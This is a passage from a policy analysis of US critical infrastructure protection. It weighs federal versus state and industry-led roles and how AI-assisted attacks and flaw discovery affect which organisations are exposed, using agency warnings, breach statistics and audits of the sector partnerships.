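| Task | Due |
|---|---|
| Publish a National Resilience Strategy | 17 June 2025 |
| Review critical infrastructure policies, including NSM-22 | 15 September 2025 |
| Review policies for keeping government running in an emergency | 15 September 2025 |
| Review preparedness and response policies | 14 November 2025 |
| Develop a National Risk Register | 14 November 2025 |

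The risk register would quantify natural and hostile threats to infrastructure to guide federal, state and company spending. States would therefore do more of the work of protection, while federal officials would still rank the threats. This division is sensible because no state can judge alone what Chinese military hackers intend.

### The unfinished review

The review of NSM-22 was still unfinished in July 2026, ten months after its deadline. The White House published a *Cyber Strategy for America* in March 2026, but that is a different document from the National Resilience Strategy.

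The delay leaves states unsure which federal jobs they are supposed to take over and who will pay. Meanwhile, the administration has kept choosing companies for federal attention, including about a hundred that CISA picked for talks, as Starks reported. The White House's *Presidential Message on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience Month* (2026), issued in November, calls critical infrastructure "the backbone of our national defense", which is hard to reconcile with leaving most of the work to counties.

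The Congressional Research Service sets out two ways Congress could settle the matter. Lawmakers could rebuild the national partnerships in statute, or they could approve the move to the states and help them take on the work. The second option would probably replace the single national system with varied local ones.

### The reasons for local control

Supporters' best argument is that operators and local officials know more about the assets than the federal government does. The person who runs a pumping station knows things that a federal official relying on a form does not, such as which valve sticks and how long the town can last on stored water. How much an asset matters also depends on the emergency. The main federal database of infrastructure includes truck driving schools and cruise ship terminals because either might become important in particular circumstances, and local emergency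 managers are well placed to judge when.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested this idea. In March 2020 CISA published guidelines on which workers were essential, to help states decide whom to exempt from orders closing workplaces. Some business leaders cited the guidelines as though they were binding, and labour groups and local authorities sometimes disputed their claims. CISA said its list was advisory. State and local authorities ruled on the disputes, and some states wrote the guidelines into their own policies. The federal government supplied a common starting point and the states decided, roughly as supporters of local control want.

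Supporters of leaving protection to states and operators can add that most failures stay local and neighbours can usually cope with them. Arizona called on its own National Guard when hackers defaced its election portal in 2025. The 2001 statute reserves the critical category for systems and assets whose loss would hurt the whole country, so leaving smaller failures to the states arguably fits what Congress wrote.

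The remaining complaint is paperwork, which is one reason some states declined to nominate assets for DHS's list. Companies complain about it too, but in 2026 their trade associations asked federal agencies to adopt common deadlines, definitions and formats for reporting attacks, according to SecurityBrief US. That is a request for better national rules, and fifty sets of state rules could be worse for a company that works across the country. Kertai (2026), in *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity*, found that the patchwork of laws already puts conflicting requirements on state and local governments and makes it harder for them to share information across state lines.

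### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Large companies have built their own version of local control, led by operators. Executives from energy, finance and telecoms had worked together for over a decade in the Tri-Sector Executive Working Group, which influenced the recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. In February 2026 they relaunched it as a non-profit, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its nine founders were JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Lumen, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy.

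Tom Fanning, who chaired the alliance's executive committee, called it "a strategic shift toward an industry-led model of national resilience". Mastercard's chief security officer said that private companies own nearly 85 per cent of the country's critical infrastructure. Ben Flatgard of JPMorgan Chase, then the alliance's chairman, said in an interview that Utility Dive published, "We can't outsource that responsibility." Private ownership means that companies must do most of the work of protection, but it doesn't settle who should set the standard or pay for that work.

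In its first 18 months, the alliance plans to map the services that several sectors depend on, such as GPS and undersea cables. Members will also write a protocol for a "polycrisis", an emergency that strikes many kinds of infrastructure at once, such as a hurricane during a major cyberattack. Companies found in earlier exercises that plans made for a single hurricane were of little use in such a case. The alliance also plans to support the government's work against hostile hackers and advise on laws and regulations.

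By 29 September the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) had nearly fifty member companies from communications, energy, finance, information technology, transport and water. It was recruiting chief executives to represent them, with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase as chair. It had added AI goals, including fixing the weaknesses that language models expose and making open-source code safer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia now belong, so several of the companies that some reformers want to designate already have a cross-sector forum without designation.

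In November the alliance warned chief executives that recent technology outages were a preview of a chaotic future and said they could act now to reduce the risks (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). Its advice to put the most important assets first closely resembles what Andersen wants CISA to do with "crown jewels", except that each company would choose its own.

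The alliance's leaders admit that it has limits. They want members with the resources to contribute, so small utilities will be consulted more than represented. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, welcomed companies organising themselves but said that such groups lack the government's secret intelligence and the antitrust protection that federal partnerships had offered. Errol Weiss of the health ISAC warned that duplicating the ISACs would confuse operators. That risk grew in April, when a second industry-run body opened with members from energy, transport, health care and other fields (HSToday, *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches*, 2026).

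The companies also want the government to stay involved. They formed the alliance partly because the administration had cut CISA's staff and abolished CIPAC, and Flatgard said they needed the government's help to succeed. Alliance members Mastercard, Visa, Google and Microsoft were among the more than 100 firms that signed an open letter on AI-driven attacks. The signers asked for more government coordination and funding but committed no money in the letter, according to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026).

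### What the states can pay for

States have less money for this work than the alliance's members do. The best recent evidence is *The Expanding Cyber Perimeter*, a September 2026 report by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) and the contractor General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT). NASCIO represents the officials who run states' computer systems. The report draws on existing data and interviews with state security chiefs. GDIT's *States and Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes the sample as chief information officers and chief information security officers across all 50 states.

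StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* reports that nearly 90 per cent of the chief information officers surveyed called cyberattacks on critical infrastructure a high concern, and 73 per cent said their statewide security plans covered its protection. Fewer budgets funded that protection: 65 per cent included money for it at state agencies, but only 31 per cent included any for local governments and special districts, which often run a single service such as water. Another 22 per cent had no dedicated money. Mischa Beckett of GDIT pointed to water facilities with four or five employees, none of whom may know anything about computer security.

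These officials have a reason to stress their needs, and GDIT sells technology services to governments. Chief information officers' budgets may also leave out money that a state spends through its water regulator or emergency managers. Still, a large share of states evidently spend nothing from their main technology budget on the organisations that would depend most on state help. The survey's sponsors also list limited legal authority as an obstacle, and more money would not fix that.

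Many state security chiefs also lack confidence in their own states' protections. In a separate survey of security chiefs from all 50 states and two territories, 26 per cent were very or extremely confident that their state's information was protected, down from 48 per cent in 2022, according to Deloitte's *State CISOs Report Lower Confidence Across the Public Sector Cyber Ecosystem* (2026).

*State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026) reports that the state officials who would take over this work are asking for more federal help. NASCIO wants Congress to renew the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which has paid for basic measures such as multi-factor authentication and staff training, according to StateTech's *NASCIO Outlines 2026 Federal Advocacy Priorities* (2026). Similarly, state election officials defended their authority in 2017 but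 protested when federal services stopped in 2025. In 2025 DHS also closed the public version of its infrastructure database, which people outside government had used for community preparedness and research.

Supporters of local control can answer that poverty is a reason to send states money, and that Congress can do so without keeping a federal list of sectors. A state can also hire one security team to serve hundreds of small utilities, and some state chief information officers already offer services to public electricity and water utilities. Texas is running a six-month pilot, Project Watershed 250, in which volunteers and technology companies help protect the water sector. This answer is persuasive for states that want to protect their utilities. The three states that sued EPA over waterworks inspections may not want to, though their complaint was about procedure.

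### Failures that cross state lines

Colonial Pipeline was carrying 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel when it shut down, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The CEO's Cyber Resilience Playbook*. Drivers queued for petrol in states whose officials had no power to inspect the company's computers. MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025) warns that attacks on several connected systems could cascade across cities and states and make recovery very hard.

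The usual reply is that the federal government should protect the few assets that serve many states and leave the rest to states and operators. Federal law already works this way in some sectors. TSA regulates the major pipelines. During a declared grid emergency, the energy secretary can order operators of critical electricity infrastructure to take specific measures, which no governor could do for a grid that covers several states.

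This division of responsibility suits pipelines better than software. Hackers who use AI to exploit one model of pump controller might hit one town in each of a dozen states within a week, and each state would see only a single odd incident. Noticing the campaign requires collecting reports from all of them, which an ISAC or a federal agency can do more easily than any one state.

### Costs that owners do not bear

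Colonial paid a ransom of nearly $4.4 million and lost several days' business, but it did not pay for the time drivers spent queuing or the sales other firms lost for lack of fuel. Economists call such losses externalities, which give an owner a reason to spend less on security than the public would want.

Suppose an outage would cost a utility $2 million and its customers $50 million, and a security upgrade costing $300,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of an outage from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. The upgrade would save the utility an average of $60,000 a year, so a careful manager would turn it down. With customers' losses included, it would save an average of $1.56 million a year, more than five times its cost. Even a manager who knows the system perfectly can therefore make the wrong choice for the town. The alliance's advice to chief executives has the same problem, because a company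 that ranks its assets by its own losses may put a system that matters greatly to its neighbours near the bottom.

Insurers and large customers press operators for better security, and an operator that fails badly may lose business. Alliance members also depend on one another. A bank that needs electricity has good reason to ask its power company hard questions, and it can now put them to the chief executive in person. These pressures are weaker for a waterworks, whose customers cannot switch to another supplier, and a rural clinic has no place in the alliance's meetings.

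States have a stronger answer for electricity, because state commissions set many utilities' prices and can let them recover the cost of security from customers. In the example, customers would pay $300,000 to avoid an average loss of $1.5 million. But a state, like an owner, can be tempted to spend too little. If Georgia paid to harden a pipeline that also supplies Virginia, its taxpayers would bear the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit. Federal grants could make up the difference, but officials would have to decide which operators' failures do the most harm to people in other states. That takes much the same analysis as drawing up a national list.

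## Which targets AI makes attackable

The four views disagree first on the factual question of whom attackers can reach now that they could not reach before. If AI has exposed industries that hackers used to leave alone, some of those industries may need to be added to the list of critical sectors. If it has mostly increased attacks on hospitals, waterworks and town halls, which have been on the American list for years, lengthening the list does little for the victims.

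### What makes an attack worth the trouble

A criminal who wants money gains from an attack when the chance of payment times the sum exceeds the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that one small clinic in ten would pay $40,000 to recover its files, so the expected payment is $4,000. If the attack takes $10,000 worth of skilled labour, the criminal would lose money and leaves the clinic alone. If AI does most of the work and the cost falls to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable. A hospital group with the same one-in-ten chance of paying $2 million offers an expected payment of $200,000, so it is worth attacking at either cost.

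The smallest payment that makes an attack worthwhile is the cost of the attack divided by the chance of being paid. That minimum falls from $100,000 at the old cost to $10,000 at the new one. The newly exposed organisations are those that would pay an amount in between, and most of them are small.

On this reasoning, a dentist, a builder and a village waterworks with the same money and the same defences are equally attractive to attackers. AI therefore exposes smaller organisations in every industry more than it exposes new sectors. The American sectors already include small organisations, but the EU's NIS2 directive normally excludes them, and about 99 per cent of EU businesses have fewer than 50 staff. The falling cost of attacks is therefore a better argument for revisiting the EU's size rule than for adding a seventeenth American sector.

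Among other omissions, the model treats each attack separately, although a gang has only so many skilled people. Five hackers who can manage 40 break-ins a year will choose the 40 most promising victims and ignore thousands of others that would also pay. If AI lets them manage 400, they will work further down the list, but they will also try the biggest targets more often. Large organisations, which were always worth attacking, may therefore face many more attempts.

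The model also assumes that attackers want money. A government preparing sabotage does not need the victim to pay, and may attack a small town's water supply because the town is next to a naval base. Cheaper attacks help such a government too, but its choice of targets depends on its aims.

Defenders can also change the calculation. If good backups cut the chance that a clinic pays from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the attacker's expected gain falls to $800, and even the $1,000 attack loses money. The case for a few basic requirements rests on this calculation.

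### Warnings from Britain and the United States

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post published on 24 November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The attackers worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply, often with openly available AI models. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

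This fits the model well, since the cost fell and the methods stayed the same. The agency did not say how many incidents there were, so outsiders cannot tell whether "marked" means a fifth more or five times as many. It also knows mainly about attacks that victims report or that it investigates itself. The current tools are noisy, which helps investigators detect and recognise them, but the agency's account might omit an attacker who used AI quietly.

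Three weeks earlier the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come, though officials conceded that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in step with the number of software flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements probably concern different things, since attackers were making more use of old weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords and exposed systems, before they made much use of flaws newly found by AI. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. If their goals stay the same, attackers should remain interested in much the same sectors.

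On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Drawing on its own investigations and reports from victims, the bureau described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world "across multiple critical infrastructure sectors", including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the bureau did not name the agencies attacked or the people responsible. She also reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure.

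The victims both agencies report belong to sectors already on the American list, but this is limited evidence that attackers favour those sectors. CISA's job is to help organisations in them, so its cases would show this pattern even if attackers were hitting law firms and builders just as hard. The 16 sectors also include shops, restaurants, farms and offices, so almost any large campaign will affect several of them.

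In August, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated malware against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and similar machinery, in energy, water and agriculture. TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as saying that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". The headline mentions an unprecedented scale, but the article does not give a number of victims, and the agencies did not identify the attackers. All three industries have been on the American list of critical infrastructure since at least 2003. The agencies gave the familiar advice to keep the controllers off the internet and update their software promptly.

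In July, a month before that warning, someone attacked the control equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, with signs of Iranian involvement. TechRadar does not say that the attackers used AI, but the case is evidence against assuming that small losses will stay scattered. Creating a new critical infrastructure sector in the United States would add nothing for these systems, because water is already one.

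The NCSC's *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) forecasts such attacks, while American agencies described them in August as "an active threat". Part of the difference may come from how each defines an AI-powered attack. Malware that a person wrote with an AI's help is already in use, while the British forecast may be about attacks that AI carries out largely by itself.

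### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published a count of incidents, which the British and American warnings lack. Its Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's preliminary figures, which the commission had never published before. Companies reported 2,094 incidents between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The monthly figure stayed below 200 until June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that companies reported 303 incidents in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day in October, five times September's rate.

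The commission's figures leave out banks and telecoms companies, so the true total is higher. They also contain little information about AI, which observers suspect is behind many of the breaches. The British and American agencies date the rise to September and October, which fits that suspicion, but no one has traced the 830 incidents to their causes.

Of the 830 incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each. This is consistent with attackers reaching smaller organisations, but the number of people affected is a loose measure of an organisation's size, because a company with 90,000 customers is not very small. Large companies are also affected. A survey by the research firm Teikoku Databank found that nearly one in three large Japanese companies had suffered or suspected a leak, according to News On Japan's *Nearly 30% of Large Japanese Companies Report Data Leaks*.

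A more serious problem with reading the figures as a count of attacks is that when hackers break into a company that stores data for others, each of its customers may have to file a report. One attack on a shared supplier could produce hundreds of incidents in the commission's statistics. The October surge may therefore reflect a change in whom attackers targeted as well as in how often they attacked.

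### Victims inside and outside the lists

Xinhua named several Japanese organisations that reported possible leaks in a single week of October. The American and European lists do not apply to them, but similar companies exist elsewhere, so a rough check against those lists is still possible.

| Victim | Place on the American list | Place under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Life, an insurer | Financial services | None; a separate EU law covers insurers |
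| Don Quijote, discount shops | Commercial facilities | None |
| Ryohin Keikaku, which runs the Muji shops | Commercial facilities | None |
| Matsuya Foods, restaurants | Food and agriculture | None as a restaurant owner |
| Bandai Namco Entertainment, video games | Hard to place | None |
| Kyushu University | Government facilities, through the education subsector | Each country decides |
| Kyushu University's hospital | Health care | Health |
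| All Nippon Airways | Transport | Transport |

Seven of the eight organisations fit an American critical infrastructure sector. Only the hospital and the airline clearly fit NIS2. The others are large, but their industries are missing from NIS2's annexes. A European relying on this table might conclude that the EU should add shops and restaurants to the annexes.

That would be a mistake, because the table shows who lost data, while the lists are meant to protect essential services. A shop whose customer records leak can still open the next morning. Its customers may suffer fraud, which data protection law addresses, but the country doesn't lose an essential service. For the same reason, most of Japan's breaches would not meet the American statute's test of "incapacity or destruction". The sample is also biased, since journalists name the companies their readers know, and it includes no small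 organisations.

The FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2023 gives a baseline from before the autumn of 2026. Organisations in the 16 sectors accounted for 1,193 of 2,825 complaints, or about 42 per cent, about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Fourteen of the 16 sectors had at least one victim. The FBI depends on victims to come forward, and small ones often don't. Even so, more than half of the complaints came from outside the sectors as the FBI sorted them, so the list leaves out a substantial share of victims.

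This does not mean the list should grow to include the remaining victims. They are presumably a mix of builders, lawyers, accountants and other businesses, few of which would affect the country much by closing for a month. They also fail the first test DHS proposed in 2021, because they do not form an industry with a common function. They need the same basic precautions as everyone else, and they can have those without being designated critical.

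ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, examined 4,875 incidents from the year to June 2025 in its 2025 threat report. Public administration suffered about 38 per cent of them, largely because activists briefly knocked government websites offline. A little over half of all the incidents involved organisations that NIS2 classes as essential. The rest involved organisations that it classes as important or that fall outside the directive, including those too small for it. Victims of small attacks rarely make the news or contact an agency, so organisations below the size threshold almost certainly make up a larger share of victims than any count of known incidents shows.

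Europe's gap is therefore easier to describe than to measure. Adding a nineteenth sector to NIS2 would change nothing for a small waterworks that the directive leaves out because of its size, but lowering the size threshold for water might help.

### More flaws found, few of them used

People who expect a flood of attacks often point to the number of software flaws that AI has found. CVE, the public catalogue of flaws, passed 100,000 new entries for 2026 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a count of 100,222 from VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and attacks on them. Another count was slightly lower. Josh Bressers, a VulnCheck researcher, attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's programme for finding flaws this way accounted for only 442 entries, about half a per cent, so many different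 researchers and companies must be doing this.

VulnCheck says that attackers use about 1.4 per cent of these flaws and that the proportion has held steady. In July the company had found that attackers were using about 1 per cent of the flaws discovered by AI, and one of its researchers thought AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

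If attackers used 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws in both years, the number they used rose from about 670 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026. Other measures show a smaller rise. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, found a 105 per cent rise in recorded flaws in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws known to be used in attacks rose 37 per cent. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Allowing for the shorter period, that is a rise of about two-thirds.

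These ratios need care. Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks flaws and attacks on them, deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organisations may now issue catalogue numbers than before, which could explain some of the growth in recorded flaws. CISA adds a flaw to its list only after it has evidence of an attack, so flaws that researchers disclosed this autumn may be added later. The list also counts flaws rather than victims. Attackers need only a few flaws that work, and can use the same one against thousands of organisations.

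The flaw counts are poor evidence of how many organisations came under attack, but better evidence of how little time defenders have. Google's researchers watched one group of attackers begin using a flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product, within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more groups followed within the week. An AI research agent had found that flaw. The researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study a published fix and work out what it repairs than to look for unknown flaws themselves. Defenders then have to install each fix before attackers can use it, and the organisations that install it last, which tend to have one technician or none, are the most exposed.

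Talos says AI models are working through decades of old code and have so far found only known types of flaw. It expects the surge in discoveries to pass once the models clear this backlog and developers use AI to check new code before release. Discoveries of an earlier type of flaw, first identified in 2000, fell in the same way after peaking in 2005. This forecast is plausible for software that updates itself, but less reassuring for waterworks with old controllers, where a flaw may remain long after others have fixed it. A government that redrew its list of critical sectors to suit the peak would be left with the new list for a decade afterwards.

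### One supplier, thousands of victims

The best evidence of a new kind of target comes from Japan, where attackers have turned to companies that hold data for other companies. Companies that provide businesses with cloud services, such as sending emails and analysing customers' behaviour, suffered fewer than ten breaches a month until the summer. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a survey by the MM Research Institute counted 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. The rise is clear, although the institute's figures can't be combined with the government commission's because the institute counts far fewer breaches.

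On 13 November hackers attacked KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, and caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. The commission had received 2,094 reports from April to mid-October. If every affected company filed a report, this one attack would have produced more reports than all attacks in those six and a half months.

The cost model helps explain why attackers target shared software. Suppose preparing an attack on one widely used program costs $50,000, and each of its 500 small users has a one in ten chance of paying $4,000, for an expected gain of $400 per user. Attacking a single user would lose money. Spread over all 500, preparation costs $100 per user, and if breaking into each one costs another $100, the campaign earns twice what it costs. Attackers were already exploiting shared software before AI, as in the SolarWinds compromise. AI lowers the cost of both preparation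 and each additional victim, so programs with only a few hundred users start to become worth attacking.

OpenEMR is a free system for keeping medical records, used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers, who share the software but not a supplier. More than 100 flaws in it became public in November, and VulnCheck published many of them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes the attacks that followed on decoy copies of the system, which VulnCheck had placed in seven countries. The first attacks came within a day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight different flaws, none of which had appeared on CISA's list.

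Baines works for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of information. The United States was not among the seven countries. The 1,000 attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so there may have been few attackers. Decoys also cannot measure how many real clinics lost records. But the case shows that an official list of dangerous flaws can miss some that matter to small clinics. A clinic that waited for CISA's list would have waited at least 23 days too long.

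The US and EU sector lists both include health care, though NIS2 normally excludes small clinics. Companies like Plaid belong to the information technology sector in the United States, and in the EU many would count as cloud providers if they are large enough. The size rule works badly for software companies, because one with few staff can serve thousands of businesses, and a government can make an exception only for a company it knows about.

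The risk from shared suppliers supports the general argument for new sectors, which is that dependence on a few companies is dangerous, but it is weaker support for the particular sectors that advocates propose. An email distributor is not an AI developer, and the attacks on data centres that advocates cite most often, in the Gulf in March, were drone strikes, not cyberattacks. The Japanese cases show a need for a way to find obscure suppliers in existing sectors. CISA's selection of companies for talks does this only for the suppliers of large firms.

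### Targets that used to be too difficult

AI could widen the range of targets by making attacks easier as well as cheaper. Some organisations were safe because breaking in was too difficult for anyone but a few governments. If AI removes that barrier, more attackers could break into the best-defended companies in the country, which would strengthen the case for designating only a short list of vital firms.

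On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news item on a technology site, the agency was responding to a result from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the institute had built, and the testers had not planted a flaw in it. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk and expose less of their equipment to the internet.

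A simulated network is easier to attack than a real one in some respects, since nobody's job is likely to depend on noticing the intruder. The criminals the NCSC described a week earlier were also using cheap open models, which trail the strongest ones by some months. The result is therefore a better guide to next year than to this one. It still weakens the assumption, made by people on all sides, that large companies with good security staff are reasonably safe and that the problem lies with everybody else. Most of the hundred or so companies in CISA's talks have had the money to keep ordinary criminals out, but that may not be enough within a year or two.

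This possibility would also make the November evidence a less reliable forecast. The NCSC could say that attackers had found nothing new because they were using AI to do a junior employee's work without tiring. A model that finds its own way through a well-run network would put the clinics at more risk, along with the power grid and the largest banks, which are among the first industries any government lists as critical.

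### The outages of November

The biggest disruptions of the autumn do not seem to have been attacks. Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email failed for more than 450 million users and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the country. The business software company Workday and the NSA's classified internal network went down, the bank Chase and United Airlines had trouble, and some of Apple's services faltered. In the newsletter *AI: 'Vulnageddon' Arrives*, Parekh (2026) reports that all seven organisations denied a hack and that an upgrade or repair had gone wrong in most of the cases.

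AI's role here is indirect. It finds flaws, software makers issue urgent fixes, and operators install them in a hurry. Banks and the NSA reportedly blamed such fixes for their failures, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said patching could cause "short-term disruption", and security experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they alter core systems. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also links some of the outages to fixes for flaws that AI had found.

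Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the disruptions to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture did report a cybersecurity incident. An organisation that has just failed in public has some reason to blame a botched update rather than a break-in. The seven outages should not be treated as one event, because the link to AI-found flaws seems well supported for some of them and is a guess for others.

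Patching could plausibly cause this much trouble. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month before June and, by Talos's count, 1,415 in October. If, for illustration, each fix had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important at a particular company, 100 fixes a month would give that company about a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, and 1,400 would give it about a 75 per cent chance. Real fixes come in bundles, and careful companies test them first, which lowers the risk. But testing takes time, and the BeyondTrust case suggests that a company may have only four days.

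The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had told organisations in the spring to prepare for a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. His warning was mainly about attackers using the flaws before anyone repaired them. The outages showed that installing updates too quickly is also dangerous, and operators now have to weigh the two risks every week.

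The grounding of the country's air traffic came closer to the "debilitating impact" in the 2001 statute than any publicly known AI-enabled attack of 2026, but it wasn't caused by an attack. Air transport, banking, government and information technology have all been on the US critical infrastructure list for more than twenty years. A longer list would not have prevented the grounding, and a law requiring every fix within a few days could have made matters worse. Operators would benefit more from knowing which few fixes are urgent, which they are supposed to learn from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and from being allowed to test the rest before installing them.

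## Whether designation has made organisations safer

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure is worthwhile only if it makes the sector's organisations harder to break into or quicker to recover. The United States has designated sectors since the 1990s, but hardly anyone has measured whether designation does either. The Congressional Research Service found in 2026 that rigorous studies of the sector partnerships were scarce. The existing surveys, interviews and audits mostly measure how active the partnerships are, not how often their members are attacked or how long they take to recover.

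### What good evidence would look like

A fair test would compare similar organisations inside and outside a designation on outcomes such as serious break-ins or days without service. This is hard in the United States, because a president designates a whole industry at once, leaving no similar companies outside. Comparing one industry with another is misleading. Banks, for example, attract more attackers than florists and had better defences before they were designated.

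Legal thresholds offer a better comparison. NIS2 normally covers a food manufacturer with 55 staff but not an otherwise similar one with 45. If firms just above the threshold had fewer serious break-ins than firms just below it, the directive would be the likely reason. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 sets a similar threshold at 3,300 people served. Delays in passing national laws under NIS2 allow another comparison, because companies in some countries had duties more than a year before their competitors across the border.

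Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used this kind of delay in a 2011 study of identity theft. At different times, American states had passed laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches, so the researchers could compare identity theft before and after each law. They found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent on average.

A small improvement in safety is easy to miss. Suppose 5 per cent of small waterworks suffer a serious break-in each year and federal help reduces that to 4 per cent. To distinguish the improvement from chance, a researcher would need a year of records from nearly 7,000 waterworks with that help and as many without it. The country has enough waterworks for this, but nobody collects the records. Mandatory reporting will help only partly, because organisations with a duty to report will appear to suffer more attacks than those without one.

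Outside scans can measure security without depending on victims to come forward. CISA says that organisations joining its free scanning service typically reduce their exposure to attack by about 40 per cent in the first year. In January 2025 it published an analysis of 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations that it had scanned over two years. This is the nearest thing to a measured benefit, but CISA had no comparison group, and organisations that ask for a scan are probably readier than most to fix what it finds. CISA can also offer scans without a list of designated sectors, so the reduction may not be a result of designation.

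### Active sectors and quiet ones

According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2013 study by the political scientists Peter May and Chris Koski found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong communities of companies and officials who worked together regularly on protection. These communities were strongest where an industry already had a powerful trade association and its members each faced a fairly specific threat. All the sectors had the same formal status, so something else must explain the differences between them. However, the study measured engagement, which does not necessarily make a sector much safer.

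A 2011 survey by Hayes and Ebinger helps explain the quiet sectors. They found that companies decided what to spend on security mainly by their own calculation of costs and benefits. Many owners also believed that the government would, or should, cover the public's losses if terrorists destroyed their facilities. Designation alone does little to change that calculation, because it neither pays for equipment nor penalises companies that lack it.

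DHS was best placed to find out whether its help worked, because its staff surveyed companies' security and assessed their weak points. GAO told Congress in 2014 that the department did not systematically record why companies accepted or refused these surveys and assessments, or whether those that accepted made improvements afterwards. DHS therefore could not tell whether its visits had made companies more secure.

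In 2018 GAO asked six departments to develop ways of judging whether security efforts in their sectors worked, and none had fully done so by December 2022. In 2023 GAO sent the agencies responsible for all 16 sectors the same written questions. Only EPA, the lead agency for water, said that it tracked and assessed the effectiveness of its work. Agencies for nine other sectors collected some feedback from companies.

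The agencies often blamed the voluntary system. Officials for 11 sectors said it made their work harder, for example because they could not collect information or keep up with problems in the industry. The two agencies that lead on government buildings said they could not make even other public bodies answer questions for a risk assessment. An agency that cannot require answers will find it hard to measure its results, but it could still record what happened at the organisations that cooperated.

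### Energy, transport and water

The most detailed comparison of lead agencies comes from the successor project to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. In *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, Brooks, Fixler and Montgomery (2023) judged the agencies' performance "inconsistent at best and wholly deficient at worst". They relied on audits, public documents and interviews with unnamed officials and industry figures. They wanted to repair the system rather than abolish it, which makes their criticism more credible. Montgomery later asked Congress to add a space sector.

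They rated energy among the strongest sectors. The Energy Department's security office had about $200 million for 2023, partly because the industry had lobbied Congress to fund it. Chief executives sit on the electricity council and can commit their companies immediately. The electricity ISAC is free to join and runs a national exercise every two years. Even in this sector, company lawyers sometimes advise against sharing information with the ISAC, because it belongs to the body that writes the industry's compulsory standards.

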